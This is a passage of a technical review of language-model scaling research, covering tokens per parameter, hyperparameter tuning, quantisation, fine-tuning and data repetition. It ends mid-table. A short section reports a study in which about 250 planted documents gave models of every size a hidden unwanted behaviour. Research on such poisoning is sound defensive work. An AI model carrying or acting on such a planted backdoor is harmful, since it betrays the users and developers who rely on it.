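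Porian and colleagues' experiments explain the disagreement well but don't settle the exact ratio. The team tuned the smaller models at 20 tokens per parameter, which could have favoured that ratio, though they argue that the effect is small because the untuned settings already suited longer runs. Their prediction of 77 billion parameters also extrapolates to about 23,000 times the largest budget on their grid. At that distance, a change of 0.01 in the exponent changes the prediction by about 10%, so its closeness to Chinchilla's 70 billion is partly luck.

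The faults in the original set-up hurt small models most and mattered less as size increased. This kind of error is dangerous because it changes the slope of the fitted line, which researchers extrapolate. Kaplan and colleagues had measured the benefit of more parameters combined with the shrinking harm from a training recipe that didn't suit small models.

### Refitting the laws in 2025

The exponent of 0.5 is now widely accepted, but the best number of tokens per parameter is less certain than the usual figure of 20 suggests. Even the tuned runs of Porian and colleagues gave 14 to 16 on one dataset and 11 to 22 on another.

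Li and colleagues showed how much the answer depends on choices made in the analysis. They surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws, of which only 19 came with analysis code and 15 lacked an explanation of how parameters or computation were counted. They then refitted scaling laws to three sets of runs: runs of their own models, which had 12 million to 1 billion parameters; those of Porian and colleagues; and 245 Chinchilla runs recovered from a figure in the original paper.

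Fitting different subsets of the Chinchilla runs drastically changed the recommended model size and amount of training data. For a budget of about 7 × 10^23 operations, the recommendations ranged from 30 billion parameters with 4 trillion tokens (133 tokens per parameter) to 300 billion parameters with 400 billion tokens (1.3 per parameter). Fits to runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter gave optimal ratios below 18 at large scale, and fits to runs with at least 22 gave ratios above 22. Dropping the models above about 100 million parameters also changed the result substantially.

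Fits to their own models gave stranger results. One fit put the optimum at 8 trillion parameters and 10 billion tokens for a similar budget. That is an extrapolation to 8,000 times the size of the largest model in the data, which had 1 billion parameters.

Results like these support a common view that researchers cannot learn scaling laws from models with fewer than about 100 million parameters. If that were true, it would exclude most academic groups from scaling-law research.

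### Hyperparameter sensitivity in small models

Lourie and colleagues argue that small models do follow scaling laws, but that researchers rarely tune them well enough to see it. They trained models with 4 to 268 million effective parameters, doubling the size each time. At each size they tried random combinations of seven hyperparameters, including batch size, learning rate, warmup length and weight decay, with 867 combinations at 4 million parameters and 64 at 268 million. Each run lasted for up to 32 tokens per effective parameter, and they measured the loss at eight points during training to cover many pairs of parameter count N and token count D.

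They fitted the law to the models of 4 to 34 million parameters and checked its predictions on the larger ones. The result depended on how many combinations they had tried for each size:

| Combinations per size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No scaling law visible |
| 16 | Too much noise to estimate a law reliably |
| 64 | A clear law that predicts larger models poorly |
| 256 | An accurate law |

With the full search, the typical error for the 268-million-parameter model was about 0.004 bits per character, a unit that measures the loss per character of text instead of per token. Other refinements were less important for detecting the law, though some made it much more precise. Choosing the best combination separately for each token budget halved the squared error of the predictions, and lowering the learning rate at the end of training cut it by 98%. Learning-rate decay therefore matters for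 predicting the loss, even though Porian and colleagues found that it hardly affects the best split.

Small models need a longer search because fewer of their possible settings work well. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would all miss this range 72% of the time at the smaller size and 27% of the time at the larger one. A short search therefore overstates the loss of small models more than that of large ones. The same kind of error misled Kaplan and colleagues, and it can arise even when a researcher tunes every model equally.

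The percentages depend on the ranges the team searched, such as 0.00001 to 0.1 for the learning rate. A narrower range around good values would raise both percentages, so the comparison between sizes is more informative than either percentage alone.

Parameters and tokens grew together in these runs, so parameter count alone does not explain the rise from 7.9% to 28.1%. Lourie and colleagues used intermediate measurements to examine the two separately. Adding tokens sharply reduced the sensitivity of large models but barely changed that of small ones, and adding parameters sharply reduced it in long runs but barely in short ones.

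Near the best settings, only a few directions in hyperparameter space affect the loss much. The team calls their number the effective number of hyperparameters, γ, and it also depended mainly on parameter count. It fell to about one in the larger models and changed little with more tokens. The team estimates that the gap between the best result of M random tries and the best possible loss shrinks as M^(−2/γ). If 100 tries are enough when γ is 2, about 14 give the same quality when γ is 1, and about 860 when γ is 3. This calculation leaves out random variation between runs. The team also warns that γ might behave differently in models that scale their learning rates and initial weights with width.

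This account explains some of the instability Li and colleagues saw. They searched over learning rates but kept the batch fixed at about 1 million tokens, twice the size Kaplan and colleagues used. Some of Li and colleagues' runs with 12 million parameters lasted only 100 steps. Porian and colleagues had already found that small models do badly with large batches, so these models were probably far from their best loss whatever their learning rate. No one has tested this by repeating the experiment with smaller batches.

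The two teams give opposite advice about tuning. Li and colleagues found that searching for the best learning rate at each model size made their fits less stable than fixing it, and they recommend a fixed value or a formula based on model size. They suspected that their search missed the true optimum by a different amount for each model. The results of Lourie and colleagues support that suspicion. A thorough search removes most of this error. For a researcher who can do only a few runs per size, a well-chosen formula may still be better.

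A thorough hyperparameter search is feasible with small models because they take little compute to train. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, computation grows with the square of the parameter count, so one run with 1 billion parameters takes as much as about 65,000 runs with 4 million. Large models are less sensitive to hyperparameters, so Lourie and colleagues expect settings found at small sizes to work on them with small adjustments. But they could not find an equation that reliably predicted how the full relation between hyperparameters and loss changes with size.

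### How far a small-scale law extends

An accurate fit at small sizes is not enough to predict the loss of a very large model. Lourie and colleagues used models of up to 34 million parameters to predict the loss of a 268-million-parameter model, which has 8 times as many parameters as the largest of them and needs about 64 times the computation. They also made several independent estimates of the scaling law, each from 128 runs at each of four sizes between 4 and 34 million parameters. The estimated curves agreed near those sizes but diverged at larger ones.

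The cause is E, the irreducible loss. The losses of small models are far above E, so they provide little information about its value, and the estimates of E varied widely between samples. At a large enough scale, the two penalties almost vanish and E makes up nearly all of the predicted loss. A researcher who compares two designs by extending their curves that far is comparing two unreliable estimates of E.

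### Pre-norm and post-norm

Lourie and colleagues tested their method on a question the field had already answered. Transformers contain normalization steps, which rescale a vector to a standard size. The original 2017 design uses post-norm, which normalizes the vector after each block has added its output. Most current models use pre-norm, which normalizes only the input to each block. Researchers took several years to settle on pre-norm. A 2019 study found pre-norm better in most cases but post-norm better for translation with plenty of data. In 2020, a theoretical analysis largely settled the question by showing that pre-norm gives better-behaved corrections at the start of training. Pre-norm's advantage is greatest in deep models, which take a lot of compute to test.

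The team used models of 4, 34 and 134 million effective parameters, with the number of layers chosen at random from 2 to 48. For pre-norm models, it tried 128 combinations of settings at each size. For post-norm models, which are harder to tune, it tried 511, 512 and 128 combinations, respectively. For each design, it fitted a law to the two smaller sizes and checked it on the largest.

Post-norm was harder to work with at every stage. Fewer combinations came close to the best loss, and many runs settled at a clearly worse loss, even at the largest size. Pre-norm also reached lower losses for the same computation over the range tested. Post-norm had about four times as many tries at the two smaller sizes, so a lack of tuning probably does not explain the whole gap, although the team thinks more tuning would still improve the post-norm fit.

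Beyond the tested sizes, the fitted curves predicted that post-norm would eventually have lower loss than pre-norm if each design had its own irreducible loss, but not if they shared one. The team chose pre-norm because it was easier to tune and did better where the fits were most reliable. That reasoning is sound, but the researchers already knew the accepted answer when they chose how to interpret the curves. A team that trusted the separate fits would have drawn the opposite conclusion about large models. A stronger test would apply the method to a design question before anyone knows the answer.

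### The influence of training data across sizes

Lourie and colleagues apply their method only to changes in the model, not the training data, because it uses loss as a substitute for ability. Models trained on the same text that reach the same loss tend to score about the same on other tests, whatever their size or design, and the team confirmed this for both pre-norm and post-norm models. This relationship fails when the training text differs. For example, a model trained on encyclopedias could have a higher loss on general web text than another model and still answer more factual questions correctly.

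Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring each model on the task of interest. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) did so in *Small-to-Large Generalization* and found that changes in the training data affect small and larger models in similar ways. They trained language models of several sizes, from 40 to 760 million parameters, on ten mixtures of text. Six mixtures came from single sources, such as Wikipedia, and four from methods that select useful text automatically. They then measured each model's loss on six test sets to see whether a mixture that improved a small model's loss on a test also improved the largest model's.

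The losses of a 57-million-parameter model correlated strongly with those of the 760-million-parameter model across the mixtures, although the smaller model used 175 times less computation. On four of the six tests, the correlation was high at every size. It was weaker on the two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA, especially for the 40-million-parameter model. Small models could be informative even where they did no better than guessing, as on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. Their losses there still rose and fell with those of the largest model.

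The number of tokens per parameter stayed near the compute-optimal value at every size, so N and D grew together. The experiments therefore show that the effect of data is stable at this ratio, but not what happens when a model is heavily overtrained, as most small released models are. The ten mixtures also differed greatly, which makes a consistent ranking easier to find than it would be for the finer choices developers usually face.

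The direct evidence on how network size affects the influence of individual training examples comes from image classifiers. Khaddaj and colleagues used networks of different widths to score how much each training image helps or harms the prediction for a given test image. They then checked how well each set of scores predicted the largest network's losses after training on random subsets of the images. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the correlation was 0.21 with scores from the largest network itself and 0.19 with scores from networks up to 1,000 times smaller. Network size made little difference, but even the best scores predicted the losses poorly. On the smaller CIFAR-10 collection, the scores became much less useful only when they came from networks more than 1,000 times smaller than the largest.

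The team tested the influence of examples on language models indirectly, by using small models to choose training text for the 760-million-parameter model. That model then did much better on SQuAD and on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, than when trained on randomly chosen text. The gain began to shrink when the model that chose the text was trained with a quarter of the computation, which means about half the parameters at a fixed number of tokens per parameter.

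## Tokens per parameter

A language model can fail to reach the lowest possible loss because it has too few parameters to represent the patterns in its training text, or because it has trained on too few tokens to set those parameters well. Training is *capacity-limited* when the first cause accounts for most of the gap, and *data-limited* when the second does. The ratio of training tokens to parameters, D/N, is a good guide to which applies. It also affects comparisons between methods, because a method that makes each parameter more useful can look very effective in a capacity-limited model and ineffective in a data-limited model of the same size.

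### The coupled scaling law

The basic scaling law adds a size penalty to a data penalty. Under that law, doubling D lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one, even if the small model has almost no capacity left to use the extra text. Huang and colleagues fitted a law that couples the two penalties:

loss = E + [(A/N^α)^q + (B/D^β)^q]^(1/q)

With q = 1, this reduces to the basic law. As q rises, the larger penalty makes up more of the total. At the fitted value of about 3.75, two equal penalties combine to 1.2 times either one, instead of twice, and a penalty half the size of the other adds only 2% to the total. The scarcer resource therefore determines most of the loss.

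Huang and colleagues measure N in units of 100 million parameters, excluding embeddings, and D in units of 10 billion tokens. D is an effective count, in which a repeated token counts for less than a new one. In these units, the fitted values are E = 0.5, A = 1.755, α = 0.112, B = 1.401 and β = 0.126.

These coefficients give the point at which a model passes from data-limited to capacity-limited. For a model with 100 million non-embedding parameters, N is 1 and the size penalty is 1.755. The data penalty has the same value when

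1.401/D^0.126 = 1.755

D = (1.401/1.755)^(1/0.126) ≈ 0.167

That is 1.67 billion tokens, or about 17 per parameter. For the same model, the law predicts a gradual change around this point. Each doubling in the table leaves the other quantity fixed.

| Effective tokens per parameter | Predicted loss | Fall in loss from doubling N | Fall in loss from doubling D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 2.65 | 0.071 | 0.091 |
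| 100 | 2.43 | 0.098 | 0.045 |
| 400 | 2.35 | 0.111 | 0.026 |

At 12.5 tokens per parameter, more text helps slightly more than more parameters. At 400, more parameters help about four times as much.

The dividing line depends mainly on the ratio D/N because the exponents α and β are nearly equal. If they were identical, the size penalty divided by the data penalty would be (A/B) × (D/N)^α, which depends on N and D only through their ratio. With the fitted exponents, the line falls slowly as models grow, from about 19 tokens per parameter for the smallest model in the experiment (27 million non-embedding parameters) to 13 or 14 for the largest (680 million).

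Under the same law, the compute-optimal ratio for the 100-million-parameter model is about 21 tokens per parameter, close to Chinchilla's 20. When the exponents are nearly equal, the best use of a fixed amount of compute also makes the two penalties nearly equal.

The figure of 17 is approximate and depends partly on which parameters are counted. In the model with 134 million total parameters, the line is at 17 tokens per non-embedding parameter, but at 11 per parameter if N includes both embedding tables. Counting all parameters fits the plain transformers about as well and raises α from 0.11 to 0.24. The irreducible loss E is also at 0.5, the lowest value Huang and colleagues allowed. When they removed that limit, E fell to between 0 and 0.3 and α fell too, with no increase in error.

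Even so, released models are typically trained on about 200 to several thousand tokens per parameter, far above any plausible version of the line. Research models trained at 20 tokens per parameter are close to it, and the models trained on child-directed speech are far below it.

### Loss at a fixed ratio

If tokens per parameter is a separate dimension of scale, models of different sizes trained at the same ratio should follow a common pattern. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*. They used 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on three web text datasets at 5 to 640 tokens per parameter.

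They rewrote the basic law in terms of computation, C, and the ratio, M = D/N. Since C = 6ND, a run with a given C and M has N = (C/6M)^(1/2) and D = (CM/6)^(1/2). If the two exponents are equal, substituting these gives

loss = E + [aM^(α/2) + bM^(−α/2)] × C^(−α/2)

where a and b are constants. The ratio appears only in the square brackets. At any constant ratio, then, the removable part of the loss, everything above E, should fall as the same power of C, and changing the ratio should only move the whole curve up or down. Gadre and colleagues found this pattern in models of 11 to 411 million parameters at ratios from 20 to 640.

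The bracket also gives the increase in loss from overtraining. If both exponents are 1/3 and the best ratio is 20, a model trained at 640 tokens per parameter has 17% more removable loss than the best model trained with the same computation. Matching that model's loss at 640 tokens per parameter would take about 2.6 times the computation.

Gadre and colleagues fitted the law to five small runs, only one of them overtrained. They used it to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, a run that took more than 300 times the computation of the five small runs combined. Because they varied N at each ratio, the result is good evidence that size and ratio have separate effects on loss. It does not distinguish the basic law from the coupled law, since both predict parallel curves when the exponents are equal.

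Batch size, warmup length and model shape were tuned only at 20 tokens per parameter, and the same settings were reused at every other ratio. If the best settings change with the ratio, part of the measured inefficiency of overtraining comes from poor tuning.

### The latent feedback experiment

Latent feedback is the clearest example of a method whose value depends on the number of tokens per parameter. It adds a learned transformation of the top layer's output for each token to the input for the next token. In training, most batches go through the layers twice, and the second pass uses the top-layer outputs of the first.

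The extra passes raise the computation per training token by 20 to 27%. With the same total computation, a plain transformer can therefore train for more epochs, and Huang and colleagues compared their design with a plain transformer trained this way. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay of both designs for every combination of model size and amount of unique text.

Their compute multiplier is the computation the plain transformer needs to reach a given loss, divided by the computation latent feedback needs with the same model size and unique text. A value above 1 means latent feedback saves computation. The table gives the multiplier at a budget of two plain epochs, with models named by total parameter count. Dashes mark combinations without a measured value.

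| U/N, without embeddings | 60M | 134M | 271M | 778M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 25 | – | 0.99 | 0.98 | – |
| 50 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.06 | – |
| 100 | 1.23 | 1.18 | 1.18 | – |
| 200 | – | 1.46 | 1.38 | – |
| 350 | – | – | 1.68 | – |
| 400 | 1.91 | 1.79 | – | – |

At 12.5 unique tokens per parameter, the multiplier barely changes as the non-embedding parameter count grows 25-fold. At 60 million total parameters, the multiplier doubles as the ratio rises from 12.5 to 400. The evidence that model size hardly affects the multiplier is weaker at high ratios, because only the two smallest models were tested at a ratio of 400.

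A researcher who tested only the lowest ratio would have rejected the method at every size. A series of models trained on a fixed amount of text, like Pythia's, would also have been misleading. Four combinations in the grid have similar amounts of unique text, between 8.5 and 10.9 billion tokens. Among them, the multiplier falls from 1.91 at 60 million parameters to 1.18 at 134 million, 1.06 at 271 million and 0.93 at 778 million. It falls because the larger models have fewer tokens per parameter, but someone who saw only these four results would conclude that latent feedback works in small models and stops working as they grow.

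#### Why the ratio matters here

The coupled law offers a possible explanation. In the fit, latent feedback behaves like a plain transformer with 10 to 19% more parameters, which lowers the size penalty. It also uses at least 20% more compute per token, which leaves it fewer epochs and raises the data penalty. Latent feedback therefore helps only when the size penalty is well above the data penalty.

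For this reason the break-even point is well above 17 tokens per parameter. When the compute budget equals one epoch of plain training, latent feedback starts to save computation at about 75 unique tokens per parameter. The threshold falls to 33 with two epochs, 20 with three and 12 with four. Counting repeats, the thresholds are 75, 66, 60 and 48 training tokens per parameter, a much narrower range. The law predicts the remaining decline if later epochs are worth less than earlier ones, because giving them up does less harm. At four epochs, latent feedback had a lower loss than the plain transformer even at 12.5 unique tokens per parameter, except at 778 million parameters, where the two tied.

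The benefit looks larger when measured by the multiplier than by the loss. At 60 million parameters and a ratio of 400, the plain transformer reached a loss of 2.620 after two epochs and latent feedback reached 2.599. The plain model needed almost twice the computation to close this gap of 0.021, because further epochs did little for a model already short of capacity. The differences are still larger than the noise, since the gap between the designs had a standard deviation below 0.002 over three random seeds at 134 million parameters. The design with the lower loss also did better in 59 of 71 comparisons on a set of 109 other language tasks.

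#### Limits of the experiment

The four models in the grid get deeper as they get larger, with 8, 12, 16 and 24 layers and widths from 512 to 1,536, so the table's columns do not separate the effect of parameter count from that of depth. The nearly constant multiplier at the lowest ratio makes a large depth effect unlikely, unless the two effects happen to cancel.

The comparison also holds the model's size fixed. According to the fitted law, a plain transformer enlarged to use as much training compute as latent feedback would have a loss 0.006 to 0.012 lower in every combination used for the fit. Latent feedback is therefore useful mainly to a developer who has already limited the model's size, for example to reduce the compute and memory needed to run it. A latent feedback model uses about as much compute per generated token as a plain transformer of the same size, although it needs extra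 passes to read the user's input.

The highest ratio in the experiment, 400 unique tokens per parameter, is also well below the median of 1,040 training tokens per parameter for released dense models with 1 to 10 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues predict that the savings keep growing beyond the range they tested, but they base this on the law, and there is limited evidence for the capacity gain it gives larger models.

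### Weight decay and batch size

Researchers have to choose *weight decay*, a setting that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, before they train. With AdamW, the most common optimizer for language models, the fraction is the learning rate times the weight decay. Older updates fade as the weights shrink, so the final weights are roughly an average of recent updates. Dividing the length of that average by the length of the whole run gives a timescale:

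τ = batch size / (learning rate × weight decay × D)

A τ of 0.1 means that the final weights mostly reflect about the last tenth of training.

Wang and Aitchison (2024) proposed that the best τ stays constant as models and datasets grow, based on image models trained repeatedly on the same data. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) found a different rule for language models trained on fresh text. They varied model size, training tokens, batch size and weight decay across hundreds of runs, at 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter (D/N). The best τ fell roughly as (D/N)^(−0.5), so it shrank about eightfold over that range. When they refit the rule to random subsets of the runs, the exponent stayed between about −0.51 and −0.53.

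Because they varied N and D separately, they could distinguish the effect of the ratio from the effect of the size of the run. A model with 3.3 billion parameters and 30 tokens per parameter needed about 1,000 times the computation of one with 111 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, yet its best τ was close to the fitted curve. Huang and colleagues used a similar rule, with an exponent of −0.48 for plain transformers, to start their search for good settings.

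The rule does not mean that weight decay itself depends only on the ratio. Solving the formula for weight decay gives

weight decay ∝ batch size / (learning rate × √(ND))

The training computation is proportional to the product of the parameter count N and the number of training tokens D. For a given batch size and learning rate, the best weight decay falls as this product grows, and only the timescale follows D/N.

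Tuning the weight decay has little effect on loss at moderate batch sizes. For a 111-million-parameter model at 200 tokens per parameter, it lowered the loss from 2.810 to 2.805. But differences between methods can also be small. The largest gap in the latent feedback results at two epochs was about 0.021, so using the same weight decay at every ratio could add an error about a quarter as large.

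Bergsma and colleagues found that the batch size with the lowest loss depends on the total number of training tokens, D, rather than on tokens per parameter. It grows roughly as D^0.4, regardless of model size. They also measured the critical batch size, at which a run needs twice the minimum number of tokens to reach a given loss. Larger batches still reduce the number of steps but require many more tokens. The critical batch size grew roughly as D^0.5, and another team, using a different design and no weight decay, found almost the same exponent.

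DeepSeek had earlier predicted the best batch size from total computation, and Kaplan and colleagues had predicted the critical batch size from the loss. When Bergsma and colleagues plotted their own results against computation or loss, no single curve fitted all of them, but models of the same size, or with the same number of tokens per parameter, did fall on a line.

At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, D, N and computation all grow together, so a rule based on any of them can look correct. Porian and colleagues found that the best batch size grew as N^0.7, but they had tuned their models at 20 tokens per parameter, so D grew in proportion to N. The two teams' exponents still disagree after replacing N with D, perhaps because their training recipes differed.

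### Quantisation after overtraining

Developers often round a trained model's weights to fewer bits to make it cheaper to run, which is called post-training *quantisation*. This usually raises the loss, and Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Precision* that the increase is larger for models trained on more tokens per parameter.

They trained models with 30, 60, 110 and 220 million non-embedding parameters on 1.5, 3, 6, 13 and 26 billion tokens, so the ratio ranged from 7 to 867. They then rounded the weights from 16 bits to lower precisions. At any one size, the added loss grew with the number of training tokens, and for any one number of tokens, larger models lost less. The team summarised both trends in one formula:

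added loss = K × (D^γ₁/N^γ₂) × e^(−P/γ₃)

P is the number of bits left after rounding, and K and the three γ values are positive constants. The fitted γ₁ and γ₂ were similar, so the added loss is roughly a power of D/N, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially as bits are removed. The formula fitted the measurements with an R² of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit.

This is better evidence for a ratio effect than a study of one model at different stages of training could give. Both N and D roughly double from one step of the grid to the next, so researchers can compare different sizes at nearly the same ratio. For example, the four sizes trained on 1.5, 3, 6 and 13 billion tokens, respectively, all have between 50 and 59 tokens per parameter. If the added loss depended mainly on run length, rounding would add the most loss to the largest of these four. If the exponents on N and D are equal,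 the added loss should be nearly the same for all four.

In the most overtrained small models, additional text increased the harm from rounding to very few bits by more than it improved the model, so the rounded model got worse. Overtraining and rounding are often combined because both reduce the cost of running a model. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more text packs more information into each weight, so any disturbance of the weights does more harm. They used one common rounding method for their main results and found the same pattern with two others. The models in the main grid had at most 220 million parameters. The team also checked its predictions on models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, but trained none on more than 26 billion tokens, which is about 15 per parameter at that size. The size of the effect in large overtrained models is therefore an extrapolation.

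### Fine-tuning after overtraining

Developers adapt a language model to particular tasks by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset after the main training run. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found that a longer main run can make the fine-tuned model worse, even though it keeps improving the model before fine-tuning.

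"Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune" (2025) took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, from different points in its training and fine-tuned them on Anthropic-HH, a dataset for teaching models to respond helpfully and harmlessly. After fine-tuning, the copy saved after 3 trillion tokens scored lower than the copy saved after 2.3 trillion, by up to 3% on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and by about 2% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Its scores were about the same as those of the copy saved after 1.5 trillion tokens. Each copy was fine-tuned at its own best learning rate, so a badly chosen rate does not explain the decline.

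A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens showed no such decline. OLMo-1B had processed the same number of tokens, so the token count alone probably doesn't explain its decline. But the larger model had only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for OLMo-1B. It may have avoided the decline because of its size, its lower ratio of tokens to parameters or differences between the two training recipes. It would need about 17.5 trillion tokens to reach 2,500 per parameter, the ratio beyond which OLMo-1B began to decline.

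#### Sensitivity to changed weights

The OLMo-1B checkpoints all came from one run, so the later ones differed in having a lower learning rate as well as more training. To remove this problem, Springer and colleagues trained small models from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero by the end of every run.

OLMo-15M, OLMo-30M and OLMo-90M are named for their reported non-embedding parameter counts, but the published model shapes do not match those counts. OLMo-30M has 6 layers and a width of 384, which gives 11 to 14 million weights outside the embeddings, depending on the design of the feed-forward block. Its nominal ratio of 133 to about 4,270 tokens per parameter is therefore two to three times higher when the parameter count excludes embeddings.

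Springer and colleagues first added random noise to the finished weights. The same amount of noise raised the loss on web text more in models that had trained for longer. Up to a point, the benefit of more training outweighed this growing sensitivity. Beyond that point, longer training made the noisy model worse. With more noise, the point came earlier in training.

Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave a similar pattern, including on mathematics problems, Python code and questions about social situations. Choosing the best learning rate for each task and run length reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. On two of the six tasks in the main results, performance on the task itself eventually got worse with longer training, and on four of the six, the model's predictions of ordinary web text got worse. A smaller learning rate could protect what the model already knew, but sometimes the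 model then learned less from the new data.

A simplified model explains why longer training might have this effect. Springer and colleagues analysed a linear network with two layers that learns the patterns in its data one by one, strongest first. Let σ be the strength of the next pattern, d the width and γ the size of the noise. Learning the pattern removes σ² from the error. It also gives the noise another place to do damage, which adds 2dγ²σ. The change in error after adding noise is therefore

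(2dγ² − σ) × σ

Learning strong patterns helps the noisy network, but once σ falls below 2dγ², each new pattern makes it worse. The derivation explains well how robustness and accuracy can diverge in one network. But it describes a fixed network trained for longer and has no separate variable for tokens per parameter.

#### Ratio or length of training

When a model of fixed size N trains on fresh text, D/N rises with the number of training tokens, D. Results for one small model, like the main results for OLMo-30M, therefore cannot show which of the two causes the sensitivity. Comparing the point of decline across several model sizes would be a stronger test. A decline at the same D/N in each model would favor the ratio as the explanation, while a decline at the same D would favor the length of training.

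The quantisation results make the ratio more plausible, because Kumar and colleagues did vary N, and rounding, like fine-tuning, disturbs the weights. But this support is indirect, because rounding changes the weights in a different way.

Weight decay is another possible influence. Springer and colleagues used the same learning rate, batch size and weight decay for every run, so the timescale τ fell 32-fold between the shortest run and the longest. Under the rule from Bergsma and colleagues, it should have fallen only about sixfold. The runs therefore differed in both length and how well their weight decay suited them, and the second difference may have changed how sensitive the weights became.

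Overtraining can still be a good choice despite a decline after fine-tuning. Roberts and colleagues also found that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune, but they still recommend overtraining small models that will be fine-tuned when users draw several answers to each question. They fitted their laws to 106 saved models of 5 to 901 million parameters, so their analysis did vary N. Springer and colleagues also cite an earlier study of translation that found no decline from overtraining, so the effect probably depends on the task.

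### Poisoned documents

Some findings depend on an absolute quantity of data. In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents in the training text to give the model a hidden unwanted behaviour. Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens, at or near the compute-optimal amount for each size. About 250 poisoned documents had a similar effect at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

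## Repeated data

The ratio of training tokens to parameters counts the tenth pass over a page the same as the first. But a model learns less from a repeated page than from a new one, and after enough passes the repetition can make the model worse.

On the first pass through the training data, the text is new to the model, so a correction that improves its prediction of one passage usually improves its prediction of similar passages too. By the second pass, the model already predicts that passage better than comparable new text. Many of the remaining errors concern details found only in that passage, such as the order of names in a list, and correcting them doesn't improve predictions of other text. The loss on the training text therefore falls faster than the loss on new text. When the loss on new text starts to rise, the model is *overfitting*.

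### Effective data

Muennighoff and colleagues measured the value of repeats by training more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 epochs. They assumed that each pass over the data is worth a fixed fraction less than the pass before it. Adding up the passes gives, to a close approximation,

effective tokens = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−(R−1)/R*))]

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of epochs, and R* is a constant that sets how slowly repeated tokens lose value. R* was about 15 in their runs, so each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before.

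The bracket equals 1 for one epoch. It stays close to R for a few epochs, so repeated text at first counts almost as much as new text. As the number of epochs grows, the bracket approaches 1 + R*, so training on the same text is never worth more than 16 epochs of new text. By this formula, 4 epochs are worth 3.7 epochs of new text, 16 are worth 10.5 and 50 are worth 15.4.

A direct comparison supports the first of these figures. Muennighoff and colleagues trained two models with 8.7 billion parameters, one for four epochs on 44 billion unique tokens and the other for one epoch on 178 billion. The four-epoch model's loss was only 0.5% higher.

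The formula cannot represent harm from repeating data, because effective tokens never fall as R rises. The loss of some runs, such as those with 44 epochs, rose midway through training, and the formula badly underestimated their final loss. Kim and colleagues point out that Muennighoff and colleagues left most of the overfitted runs out of their fit. Muennighoff's team expected that suitable *regularisation*, any change to training that discourages memorisation, could prevent the harm.

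### Unique tokens per parameter

A constant R* gives four epochs the same value in every model, although a model with many parameters for each token can memorise its text sooner. Huang and colleagues therefore let R* grow with unique tokens per parameter, an idea they credit to *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026). With N excluding embeddings, their fit is

R* = 14.6 × [(U/N)/100]^0.45

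At 12.5 unique tokens per parameter, this gives

R* = 14.6 × 0.125^0.45 ≈ 5.7

four epochs = 1 + 5.7 × (1 − e^(−3/5.7)) ≈ 3.3 fresh epochs

At 100 unique tokens per parameter, R* is 14.6, and

four epochs = 1 + 14.6 × (1 − e^(−3/14.6)) ≈ 3.7 fresh epochs

The limits differ more than these values do. Repeating the data indefinitely is worth at most 6.7 epochs of fresh data at the lower ratio and 15.6 at the higher one.

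The losses published by Huang and colleagues provide a check that does not depend on the formula. The table compares four epochs on a given amount of text with one epoch on four times as much, so both runs process the same number of training tokens. Both use the model with 134 million total parameters.

| U/N in the repeated run | Value of four epochs by the formula | Loss, four epochs | Loss, same number of fresh tokens | Difference |
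|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 3.3 | 2.5483 | 2.5281 | 0.0202 |
| 25 | 3.5 | 2.4826 | 2.4685 | 0.0141 |
| 50 | 3.6 | 2.4292 | 2.4234 | 0.0058 |
| 100 | 3.7 | 2.3904 | 2.3890 | 0.0014 |

The increase in loss from repeating data shrinks 14-fold from the first row of the table to the last, far more than the change in the value of four epochs would suggest. Most of this drop comes from the coupling between the two penalties in the loss. At 100 unique tokens per parameter, the model is already short of capacity, so losing a few effective tokens barely raises the loss. The difference in the last row is about the size of the random variation between runs.

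In this experiment, the loss kept falling through the fourth epoch at every model size, even at 12.5 unique tokens per parameter. Repeating data did harm in experiments with far less text per parameter or far more epochs.

### The 200-million-token experiments

Kim and colleagues looked for the best model that can be trained on 200 million unique tokens when computation is unlimited. Their models had 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.4 billion parameters, including embeddings, so unique tokens per parameter fell from 1.3 in the smallest to 0.14 in the largest.

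They began with a standard recipe that sets weight decay to 0.1, a value many developers have carried over from GPT-3, and tuned the learning rate and number of epochs for each model size. Training the 300-million-parameter model for too many epochs raised its loss. Extra parameters helped little, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million one. These results alone would suggest that large models overfit small datasets.

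The team then tuned weight decay together with the other two settings. For each model size, it changed one setting at a time by one step, moved to any better combination, and stopped when no single step lowered the loss. These are the settings it reached:

| Model | Layers | Width | Learning rate | Epochs | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150M | 6 | 512 | 0.003 | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300M | 12 | 768 | 0.003 | 16 | 1.6 |
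| 600M | 24 | 1,024 | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4B | 16 | 2,048 | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 |

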